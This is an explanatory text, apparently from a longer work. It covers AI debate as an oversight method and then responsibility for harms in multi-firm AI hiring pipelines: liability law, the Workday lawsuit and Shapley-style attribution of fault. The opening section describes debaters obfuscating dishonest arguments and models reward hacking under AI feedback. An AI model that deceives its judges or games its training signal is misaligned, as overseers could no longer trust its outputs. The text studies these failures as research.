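Barnes was impressed by the mathematics of prover-estimator debate, but did not think it should change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. The original difficulty was telling dishonest obfuscated arguments apart from honest arguments that look the same. A judge could always have avoided being fooled by rejecting both. In Barnes's view, the new protocol does not solve the examples from 2020.

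The disagreement is mostly about how often a true conclusion has a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability where many pieces of uncertain evidence point the same way, as in empirical science or a legal case. They also say that for some problems the prover won't be able to find a stable split, even when both debaters know the answer. Barnes thinks it plausible that the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments could have found more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Another hope is a protocol that shows whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. An honest debater could then win with a long, fragile argument about a subject both debaters understand well.

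Brown-Cohen and colleagues left experiments with language models to future work, and most of the experimental evidence concerns simpler debates. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several earlier studies. In those studies, judges were more accurate when two models argued for opposite answers than when the judges questioned a single model that had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

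Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debaters argued for opposing statements over three rounds and were not allowed to concede. Human judges corrected their views, but weaker AI models did not, which matters because developers would like AI to do most of the judging in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about weak judges, so the benefit may depend on the task and on how the judge uses the debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate reduced a common problem in training with AI feedback, where a model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted. However, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) concludes that such biases undermine the method.

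Debate can improve a judge's average accuracy and still fail against a debater who has learned to obfuscate. Barnes favours experiments in which well-trained judges study each question in depth, and wants researchers to ask whether the method is right very reliably. If a method raised accuracy from 60% to 70%, a large enough experiment would show a clear improvement, but a model trained on the method's verdicts would still learn from a wrong answer 30% of the time.

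## Who answers when many firms and models each did a part?

Checking each step of a pipeline may show which one went wrong, but it doesn't settle who should answer for the result. An auditor could trace Ines's rejection to one misread date within minutes. But several parties handled the date, and everyone involved has an excuse.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands* in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they contributed and what excuses they had, rather than blame only the person at the top or everyone together.

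The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates her argument for machine learning. When many people contribute to a system, a fault can be hard to trace at several levels. Inside a company, no single person makes all the development decisions, and separate teams write separate modules, often with other people's code. The finished program depends on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware or in how the hardware and software fit together.

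One of Nissenbaum's cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its makers had reused software from an earlier machine but left out the hardware locks that had stopped the same kind of error from hurting anyone on that machine.

### An excuse for everyone

The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues hold a person responsible for a harm only under certain conditions. The person must have contributed to it, known about it or been able to know, had some control over what they did, and done something wrong. On this account, a problem of many hands arises when a group seems responsible but none of its members meets all the conditions. In Ines's case, the excuses might look like this:

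| Party | Condition it can deny | Its excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Parser's vendor | Knowledge | It did not know that nobody would check the dates |
| Ranker's vendor | Wrongdoing | The ranker scored the fields it received exactly as promised |
| Head of recruitment, who set the cut at 20 | Knowledge | Nobody had reported that the parser misread dates |
| Manager | Contribution and control | She never saw Ines's page |

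The manager has a good excuse, unless she helped design the process. The parser's vendor has a weaker one. If its own tests showed that the parser misreads dates on one CV in 100, the vendor knew that some applicants would have false records. It couldn't have known that Ines would be one of them, but that is a poor defence.

Nissenbaum noticed that developers often describe bugs as inevitable, so that nobody has to answer for them. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning makes this excuse more plausible. Their example is a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe every mistake as one they had predicted.

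The head of recruitment could have compared some CVs with the parser's output. With an error on one CV in 100, checking 50 CVs would have given about a 40% chance of finding one, and checking 300 would have given a 95% chance. Whether the head of recruitment did wrong by not checking 300 depends on how much testing people can fairly expect from the buyer of a standard tool.

Sometimes everyone involved in a harm has an honest excuse. Reinhart's *The many-hands and many-causes problems* distinguishes the problem of many hands from the problem of many causes, in which a harm results from a combination of factors nobody anticipated.

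### Firms that see only their neighbours

In 2023, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh described AI products as the output of *algorithmic supply chains*, in which different firms provide the data, models, hosting and applications. A firm usually knows its own suppliers and customers but little about anyone further along the chain. They called this limit the *accountability horizon*.

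*Position is Power* (2025) applies the idea to system prompts, the standing instructions that a firm gives a language model before any user's request. Each organisation in the chain can add instructions that significantly change the model's behaviour, but it can see only its own. Suppose the developer of the model behind the summariser tells it to be brief, the summariser's vendor tells it to put leadership experience first, and the warehouse company sets a limit of one page. Each instruction is sensible, but together they leave Ruth's forklift licence, which is on the last line of her CV, out of the summary.

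Regulators would have trouble mapping these relationships. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have written much about responsibility in AI supply chains but documented relatively few of the links between organisations.

A provider of a general-purpose model can also disclaim particular uses. It might forbid customers to use the model in hiring decisions but keep selling access to companies that make hiring software. Nissenbaum used the phrase "ownership without liability" for a broader version of this, in which software firms keep their rights in a product but use licence terms to refuse responsibility for it. Some disclaimers are fair, because a developer cannot test a model for every use and should say which uses it has not tested. But a disclaimer is a weak excuse for a provider that knowingly keeps selling to a customer who ignores it.

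### Whom to hold responsible

One answer is to hold the group responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose theorem on group judgements appeared earlier, argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some groups are agents in their own right. Such a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form a judgement about its options, and controls which one it takes. This might matter in the earlier example of the safety device, where votes on the three conditions would approve a purchase that all three employees opposed. If the purchase then harmed somebody, each employee could truthfully say they had opposed it, but the company had still decided to buy.

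This works for the warehouse company, which has managers, procedures and a bank account, but it doesn't work well for the whole hiring pipeline. The parser's vendor and the model's developer may never have heard of each other, and they have no procedure for reaching a joint judgement. Penalties on a group also affect members who did nothing wrong, while those at fault may use the group to avoid blame. List and Pettit reply that people can still hold individuals responsible for their own parts, including any part they had in designing the group's procedures.

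A simpler answer is to hold the assembler or deployer responsible. The warehouse company chose the tools, connected them and could have tested them together. It is also the only party that Ines can identify. Cooper and colleagues point out that an accountable party need not have caused the harm directly. People may choose a party for its wealth, its ability to explain what happened or its position in an organisation.

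The objection is that the company can be blamed for harm it could not control, making it a moral crumple zone for its suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why the user of an AI system may not know about a risk. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several firms' technologies interact. The paper would still hold the user responsible but also consider each supplier's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm.

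Capacity to prevent harm is especially useful for deciding who answers. If 500 companies use the parser and each checks 300 CVs, together they will read 150,000 CVs to find a fault that the vendor could fix once, so the vendor is better placed to prevent misread dates. No supplier controls the warehouse company's top-20 cut, so the company is better placed to prevent harm from it.

Organisations can also assign duties before anything goes wrong. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies this approach to *systemic risks*, the large-scale risks from the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), each provider of such models must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. The provider must also supply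 the people who hold these responsibilities with staff, money, information and computing power.

Assigning a duty in advance removes some of the excuses in the table. If the head of recruitment had been in charge of checking dates, saying "nobody told me" would mean admitting they hadn't done their job. The requirement to supply resources matters too, because a named person without staff or information would take the blame without being able to do the work. But the code divides duties within one provider, and the parser's error caused harm when it passed between firms. Contracts could require the parser's vendor to flag doubtful dates and the company to check them. However, someone would first have to think of the risk, and listing duties in a contract may encourage everyone to ignore any that aren't listed.

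Making all the contributors *jointly and severally liable* avoids much of this. The injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, who can then try to recover a share from the others. The injured person doesn't have to work out who did what, and doesn't lose money if one firm has gone bankrupt.

The drawback is that a minor contributor may have to pay for everyone. A vendor that earns €500 a year from a customer might owe €1 million for an accident in that customer's product, which is 2,000 years of revenue from that customer. The vendor might test its component more carefully, buy insurance, raise its price, or stop selling a useful component to anyone whose product could hurt people. Victims also want more than money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing only on who must pay overlooks other useful parts of responsibility,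 such as being answerable for what happened. Ines may care more about getting an explanation and a second look at her application than about which firm's insurer pays.

### Product liability for software and its parts

European law combines several of these answers for defective products. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December that year. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

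Suppose a firm makes a driverless forklift. It buys a camera that detects a person in the forklift's path within half a second, and planning software that allows for one metre of travel before the brakes come on. Both work as specified. But at three metres a second, the forklift covers 1.5 metres in half a second, and it hits a warehouse worker.

The worker doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The forklift clearly lacks that safety, so its maker is liable. In van de Poel's terms, the directive removes the wrongdoing condition. It mostly removes the knowledge condition too, although a maker can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

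The camera's maker has a good defence. A component maker is liable only if its component was defective and made the product defective. It is not liable if the problem came from the product's design or the product maker's instructions. The assembler is therefore liable for harm that arises only from combining the parts. If the camera had failed to detect people at all, the worker could have claimed the full amount from either firm.

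The worker must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive allows several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut:

| What the worker shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
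| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and this kind of damage typically follows from such a defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

According to the EU directive's preamble, a claimant doesn't have to describe an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. The worker also doesn't need to find out which component failed, because the forklift's maker is liable for defective components it built in, and the firms can dispute their shares of the liability afterwards.

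The directive also limits how much liability discourages people from making useful components. It doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, though a manufacturer that builds such software into a product can be liable for the software's defects. A product's maker can agree not to recover compensation it has paid from a small software firm, but the injured person can still sue that firm directly.

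None of this helps Ines, because the directive does not cover a lost interview. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. She might have a claim under the GDPR if a breach, such as processing inaccurate data, caused her damage. The GDPR's own joint liability rule makes each responsible organisation involved in the same processing liable for the whole damage.

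The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing under national rules that require proof of fault, including victims of discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A rejected applicant will therefore lack the presumptions available to an injured warehouse worker.

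### Suing the vendor as the employer's agent

In the United States, a rejected job applicant is testing in court whether a software vendor can be held liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. Some rejections arrived within minutes. In February 2023, he sued Workday but none of the employers.

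Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* explains the legal theory. Title VII, the employment discrimination law, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination have similar wording. Mobley argues that if employers delegate part of hiring to Workday, Workday is their agent and is itself liable.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the agent theory go forward. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and, as Seyfarth reported, the claim that Workday was an employment agency. But she read the complaint as describing software that took part in decisions "by recommending some candidates to move forward and rejecting others", rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote. Her ruling, quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024), also held that employers cannot escape liability by delegating functions such as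 hiring. The agent theory therefore adds a responsible party without releasing the employer.

The main difficulty is that an agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, and employers who use Workday cannot inspect its proprietary rules. Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it, and that employers can end the contract, switch off or reconfigure features, audit the results and override individual decisions. This is a plausible reading of agency law, but the control is weak, like the warehouse manager's unused power to ask for all 1,000 CVs.

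Chang would distinguish vendors that take a substantive part in decisions from vendors that only supply a tool, such as a database without scoring. The ranker's vendor would be liable as an agent if its scores discriminated. The parser's vendor would probably count as a tool supplier, even if the parser misread dates more often on one group's CVs and the ranker then scored that group lower.

In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join together in the age discrimination claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Rulings in 2026 kept the case going. Bussing concludes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an order of 6 March changed little. On 22 June, Judge Lin let claims under California's discrimination law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court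 Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she found the claims sufficiently linked to the state because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates its screening tools there.

No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to refuse a class action and to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features with different training data, that each customer switches the features on and configures them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday concludes that a court could only decide job by job whether it acted as an agent.

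Workday is using the problem of many hands as a defence in court. If Judge Lin accepts this defence, Workday might still be an agent in some cases, but thousands of applicants would have to prove that separately. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

Workday also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. People who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, so their experiences would look alike even if the software changed who was rejected. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants were selected at the two groups of employers. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages and their expert gave no opinion on causation, so the plaintiffs may not be able to run that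 test.

### Dividing fault in Colorado

In cases under Colorado's discrimination laws, the state's new Act requires courts to allocate fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, rather than leaving the vendor's position to agency law. The Act creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits.

Suppose an applicant wins $100,000, and the court assigns 60% of the fault to the warehouse company and 40% to the ranker's vendor, which is bankrupt. If each pays only its own share, which is fairer to the company, the applicant gets only $60,000. Under joint and several liability, the company would owe the full $100,000 and would bear the loss from the vendor's bankruptcy.

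A developer is liable only to the extent that a customer used its technology as intended, marketed or contracted for, and only if the technology materially influenced the decision. The first condition protects a vendor whose customer misuses its product. Under the second, if ten tools each supply a tenth of a score and none has a material influence by itself, none of their developers would share the fault, and the company would have to answer for all of it. The Act gives no formula for relative fault, and a later section looks at ways to calculate each component's share.

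The Act also voids contract terms that shift one party's liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions to the other party. A large vendor therefore cannot use its bargaining power to make a small employer pay the vendor's share. The Act makes an exception for a developer that met its documentation duties and whose customer used the technology in a way the developer had not intended.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

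AI agents can add firms to the chain while they work. Suppose the manager asks a hiring agent to find 20 good candidates. The hiring agent uses a screening agent from another firm, and the screening agent passes the CVs to a third firm's date reader. Nobody at the warehouse company chose the date reader or knows that it exists.

In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed a system of *authenticated delegation*, based on the protocols that let people log in to one website with their account from another. A signed digital credential links an agent to the person it acts for and lists what it may do. If each agent passes on signed permissions in the same way, an investigator can follow them back to the manager. For Ines, the records might answer some questions and leave others open:

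| Question | Could the records settle it? |
|---|---|
| Whose credential did the screening agent use? | Yes |
| What did that credential permit, and until when? | Yes |
| Which agent first reported two years' experience? | Yes, if agents also sign their outputs |
| Had someone stolen the credential? | Not by themselves |
| Should the screening agent have checked the date? | No |
| Would seven years have earned Ines an interview? | No, someone would have to run the screening again |
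| Did the manager mean to let software reject people? | Only if she said so in the instructions |

Signed outputs would weaken the excuse that nobody can tell where the error began. Cooper and colleagues call tracing harm through a machine learning pipeline "an addressable technical challenge", and that seems right for a misread date. But a valid signature shows only that a message came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody altered it afterwards, so a message with a false date can still have a valid signature.

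Permissions that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination, like those of the earlier agents that could read patients' files and post to a public website. Each agent's credential would be valid. An investigator would need to examine the whole network of permissions to find the problem, but each firm may hold only the records of its direct partners.

Delegation records also begin too late to cover some of the most important choices. Before their work on supply chains, Cobbe and colleagues had argued for *reviewability*. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes this as organisations recording relevant information throughout the process, starting with what problem the system is meant to solve and how it will affect people. Such a record could show who chose a limit of 20 and why, while a chain of credentials would show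 only that the agents had permission to apply it.

The product liability directive gives firms some legal reason to keep good records, because a court should presume that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. But a full record of the hiring pipeline would contain the personal details of 1,000 applicants, and sending it to every firm would create a new privacy risk. Each firm could instead keep its own part and give the others a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match the record if anyone altered it. Ines would then need a court or regulator with the power to make every firm hand over its originals, including a date reader in another country.

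## How can each component's share of influence be calculated?

Under Colorado's Act, courts divide fault between developers and deployers, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. Good records would show what each component did to Ines's application, but not how much each one contributed to the result. Game theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1950s, calculating how much power each voter has in a committee. Their best-known measure is the Shapley value. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds on it to divide credit among AI agents that work as a team.

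### Three scores for the same rule

Suppose the warehouse company's new rule is that an applicant gets an interview if a filter, F, passes them and at least one of two reviewers, R1 and R2, approves them. Nobody gets an interview without passing F, but either reviewer can replace the other, so F should score higher than each reviewer, by an amount that depends on the measure of influence.

To find the *Shapley values*, imagine that the three components give their approval one at a time, in random order. One of them will complete the set of approvals the applicant needs:

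| Order of approval | Component that completes the set |
|---|---|
| F, R1, R2 | R1 |
| F, R2, R1 | R2 |
| R1, F, R2 | F |
| R2, F, R1 | F |
| R1, R2, F | F |
| R2, R1, F | F |

F completes the set in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Each reviewer completes it in one order and gets 1/6. The values add up to 1, so they divide the whole result. If the result is an amount, such as money or points, a component's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it joins.

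The *Banzhaf index*, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, is the chance that a component's verdict would decide the outcome if each of the others tossed a fair coin to choose yes or no. It does not involve an order. F's verdict matters unless both reviewers say no, which happens one time in four, so F scores 3/4. R1's verdict matters only if F says yes and R2 says no, so R1 scores 1/4, as does R2. These scores add up to more than 1 because two components can be decisive at once. For example, if F and R1 say yes and R2 says no, either F or R1 could stop the interview by changing its verdict.

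The *degree of responsibility* applies to one actual case. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define it as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the component. If a candidate wins an election 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote mattered, so each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, no other voter has to switch, so each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1.

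Suppose all three components approve Ruth. Her interview already depends on F, so *N* is 0 and F's degree of responsibility is 1. It would depend on R1 only if R2 had rejected her, so *N* is 1 and R1's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same goes for R2.

| Measure | F | R1 | R2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | How should we divide the whole result? |
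| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | How often would this verdict decide, if the others were random? |
| Degree of responsibility (all three approve) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | How close did this outcome come to depending on this verdict? |

The Shapley and Banzhaf scores differ because they weight the same situations differently. The coin tosses in the Banzhaf score make the four possible combinations of verdicts from R1 and R2 equally likely. In the random order used for the Shapley score, F is equally likely to come first, second or third, so the case where neither reviewer has approved yet gets a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/4. F can't complete the set in that case. The degree of responsibility is not an average. If R2 had rejected Ruth, R1's degree of responsibility would have been 1, but its other two scores would have stayed the same.

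A court that has to divide $100,000 among three firms needs shares that add up to the whole, and the Shapley value provides them. The Banzhaf index is more useful for assessing the rule before anyone applies. The degree of responsibility would suit Ruth better, because she wants to know about her own case.

### Splitting the filter

Suppose a regulator covers any component that scores above one half. F is covered whether the regulator uses the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index. F's vendor then splits F into two modules, F1 for experience and F2 for qualifications, and an applicant must pass both. The same applicants pass as before.

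Four components can approve in 24 orders. F1 completes the set only if F2 and at least one reviewer have already approved. That happens in six orders where F1 comes last and four where it comes third, so its Shapley value is 10/24, or 5/12. For the Banzhaf index, F1 decides the outcome if F2 says yes (a chance of 1/2) and at least one reviewer says yes (3/4), which gives 3/8. F2's scores are the same. More modules lower the scores further:

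| Modules in the filter | Shapley value of each | Sum of Shapley values | Banzhaf index of each | Sum of Banzhaf indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 5/12 | 5/6 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/10 | 9/10 | 3/16 | 9/16 |
| 10 | About 0.1 | About 0.98 | About 0.0015 | About 0.015 |

With two modules, neither has a Shapley value above one half, so the regulator's rule exempts both. Yet the filtering stage still excludes the same people, and its total Shapley value has risen from 2/3 to 5/6. The total rises because both modules are essential, and adding essential components makes it more likely that one of them is the last one needed. Each reviewer's Shapley value falls from 1/6 to 1/12, although the reviewers do the same work as before.

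Splitting the filter can lower the degree of responsibility for rejections, and the rule is mainly meant to protect people who are turned down. Both modules still score 1 when an applicant succeeds. If the reviewers would have approved someone whom the original filter rejected, the filter's degree of responsibility was 1. If both new modules reject that person, each has 1/2, which is not above the threshold. If ten modules all reject them, each has 1/10.

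A component's score therefore depends on how the pipeline is divided. To avoid this problem, the regulator could also score related components as one player. If the filter's modules are treated as a single component with one verdict, the filter has a Shapley value of 2/3 and a Banzhaf index of 3/4, however many modules it has. Adding the modules' separate scores doesn't give the same result, since the Banzhaf indices of ten modules total only about 1.5%. The European Commission follows the same reasoning in its draft rule on split architectures, which is based on joint outputs.

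### Splitting and merging voters

Mathematicians had already found this effect in voting. Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, used a condition about merging players to single out the Banzhaf index. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, explains that when two players merge and always act together, the condition requires the merged player's score to equal the sum of their old scores. The two modules' Banzhaf values meet this condition, because 3/8 + 3/8 equals the merged filter's 3/4, but their Shapley values do not, because 5/12 + 5/12 = 5/6 and the merged filter's Shapley value is 2/3.

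Lehrer's condition covers only two players at a time. In a filter with three modules, each has a Banzhaf index of 3/16. Merging two of them gives a component with an index of 3/8, but it also raises the third module's index from 3/16 to 3/8, because that module now depends on one other coin toss instead of two. Merging the remaining two gives 3/4. Adding the three original scores would miss the increase in the third.

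Splitting matters much less when components do not interact. *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value* (Besner, 2021) proves that merging players that do not interact leaves everyone else's Shapley value unchanged and gives the merged player the sum of the old values. The ten data-cleaning steps in the earlier example each took 0.15 points off an applicant's score, so each step's Shapley value, measured in points, is a loss of 0.15. Any five steps together account for a loss of 0.75, whether an auditor scores them separately or as one. The steps interact only when the auditor measures rejections instead of points, because the company rejects anyone who scores below 70.

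Most research on splitting concerns voters who want more power, not less. In 2008, Yoram Bachrach and Edith Elkind used the Shapley value to study how a voter could gain by dividing their votes between two identities. Aziz and Paterson (2009), in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*, did the same with the Banzhaf index and also studied mergers. The four researchers combined their results in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014).

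In one set of examples, three voters have two votes each, and one of them splits into two voters with one vote each. The Banzhaf scores here are scaled so that everyone's add up to 1:

| Votes needed to win | Voter's share before | Shapley share after splitting | Banzhaf share after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The same split can raise, lower or preserve a voter's power, depending on the rule. Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can at most double a voter's total share by either measure.

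The warehouse rule behaves the same way. It is equivalent to giving F two votes and each reviewer one, with three votes needed for an interview. The vendor's split gave each module a veto. If each module had instead received one of F's two votes, any three approvals out of four would have been enough, and the pair's total Shapley value would have fallen to 1/2. How the decomposer recombines the results therefore matters as much as the number of modules.

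Aziz and colleagues also prove that determining whether a voter can gain by splitting is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. Rey and Rothe (2013), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, showed that the problem is almost certainly harder still. This difficulty, which Aziz and colleagues see as a barrier to manipulation, would do little to stop the filter's vendor, who only wants each module to score lower and can achieve that by adding more modules that everyone must pass.

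Sellers of training data have an incentive to split what they supply to increase their total share, whereas software vendors split to make each part's share smaller. Suppose a developer needs datasets from two sellers, can't do without either, and divides a payment between them by Shapley value. Each seller gets half. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) shows that if one seller splits its dataset into two indispensable parts under different names, each of the three names gets 1/3, so that seller collects 2/3. With nine parts, it would collect 90%.

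### Who chooses the groups?

Scoring related components as one player counters the vendor's trick, but someone has to decide which components are related. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) warns that a group's score can change with the way an analyst groups everyone else. Suppose the warehouse company calls R1 and R2 a single "review stage". The pipeline now has two essential components, F and the review stage, and each scores 1/2 by both measures. F's score was above 1/2 before the regrouping, and it fell although the vendor hadn't changed F.

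Part of the problem is assuming that each component tosses a fair coin. Two reviewers tossing coins produce at least one approval 75% of the time, but a review stage treated as a single coin toss approves only 50% of the time. If auditors used the review stage's real approval rate, F's chance of being decisive would be the same whether they counted one reviewer or two. They would still need to group F1 and F2, because F1 can decide an outcome only when F2 passes the applicant.

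A regulator could calculate scores for several reasonable groupings and cover a component if its own score or its group's score exceeded the threshold in any of them. This would cover F under either description of the reviewers. It would also cover some components that do little, so the regulator would need to limit the groups to components that share a function, supplier or purpose.

Courts might want scores for both the group and its members. The Owen value, which *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) analyses, first divides the result among groups, then divides each group's part among its members. The filter gets 2/3 as before, and each of its two modules gets 1/3. If different firms had made the modules, a court could divide the filter's share of the fault between them without increasing the total.

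### Finding the cause of one rejection

Averages over possible cases do not explain why Tomas was rejected. Earlier, the but-for test identified no single cause, but the NESS test identified the ranker's score and not the manager's licence requirement. Under the NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome.

The verdict depends on what "sufficient" means, and Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, argues that the test never defines it properly. In an example from Richard Wright, who developed the test, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it. David then shoots Pamela, who dies before the poison works. The tea being poisoned and Pamela drinking it seem sufficient for her death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright replied that the set of sufficient conditions must also include Pamela being alive when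 the poison took effect, but she was already dead by then. Halpern objects that anyone who drinks the poison will die, whether from the poison or from something else first, so the two original conditions are already sufficient in the ordinary sense.

The same objection applies to Tomas. Having no licence guarantees that he won't get an interview, whether or not the manager sees his page. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) deals with this by writing the situation as equations, each showing what directly determines one thing. One equation for Tomas would be that he is rejected if the ranker drops him or the manager turns him down. Another would be that the manager turns him down if she reads his page and he has no licence. She never read it, so she never turned him down, and nothing connects the missing licence to his actual rejection. Beckers also adds a condition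 about what would have happened otherwise, to combine the NESS test with the counterfactual approach.

In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used equations of this kind to define *actual causation*, meaning what caused a particular event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a simpler version. An investigator changes the suspected cause and may hold any other facts fixed as they actually were. If the outcome then changes, the suspected cause counts as an actual cause.

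In Halpern's main example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. To test whether Suzy's throw was a cause, the investigator removes it but holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. The bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. Removing Billy's throw changes nothing, because Suzy's rock still hits.

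To test whether the ranker's decision caused Tomas's rejection, the investigator changes that decision while holding fixed the fact that the manager did not turn him down. Tomas is then no longer rejected, so the ranker's decision was a cause. If the investigator instead gives him a licence and leaves the ranker's decision unchanged, he is still rejected, so the missing licence was not a cause.

If two filters running in parallel had both rejected him, changing only one would have made no difference. Halpern's definition then counts the pair as the cause and each filter as part of it. The definition also requires that no part of the group would pass the test on its own. This solves the problem from the first section, where removing several things at once could make the summariser's choice of font look like part of a cause, because the two filters pass the test without the font.

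The definition also works for the ten data-cleaning steps that lowered an applicant's score from 71 to 69.5. Undoing any four of them, but no fewer, would bring the score back above 70, so any four form a cause. Each step becomes decisive only after three others are undone, so its degree of responsibility is 1/4. Each has a Shapley value of 1/10 and a Banzhaf index of about 16%. A rule with a threshold of one half would exempt all ten steps, even though together they account for the entire rejection.

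Which events count as causes depends on what the investigator includes in the equations. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and the equations don't record whose rock hit it, the two throws are indistinguishable, and both count as causes under Halpern and Pearl's original definition. Halpern regards this dependence as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which equations describe the world better. But in a hiring dispute, the employer may be the only party that knows enough to write the equations.

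Freezing facts can also create strange situations. In the test for Tomas, the manager reads the page of an applicant without a licence and does not turn him down, though she always would. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern added a theory of what normally happens, because equations alone sometimes led to verdicts that most people would reject. Ruling out abnormal situations can change the scores. The ranker's degree of responsibility for Tomas's rejection is 1 if the investigator may freeze the manager's inaction. If not, the investigator must first give Tomas a licence, and the ranker's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2.

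### Influence that runs through later components

The parser doesn't reject anyone itself, so its mistakes affect the outcome only through what other components do with them. A *path-specific effect* is the part of a component's influence that reaches the outcome along one route.

Suppose the parser misreads a date. The ranker may then give the applicant a lower score, and the summariser may write the wrong number of years on the page the manager reads. An auditor can separate these routes by sending the correct date to one component and the wrong date to the other. With invented numbers, the results might be:

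| Date sent to the ranker | Date sent to the summariser | Chance of an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 1% |
| Correct | Wrong | 2% |
| Wrong | Correct | 3% |
| Correct | Correct | 10% |

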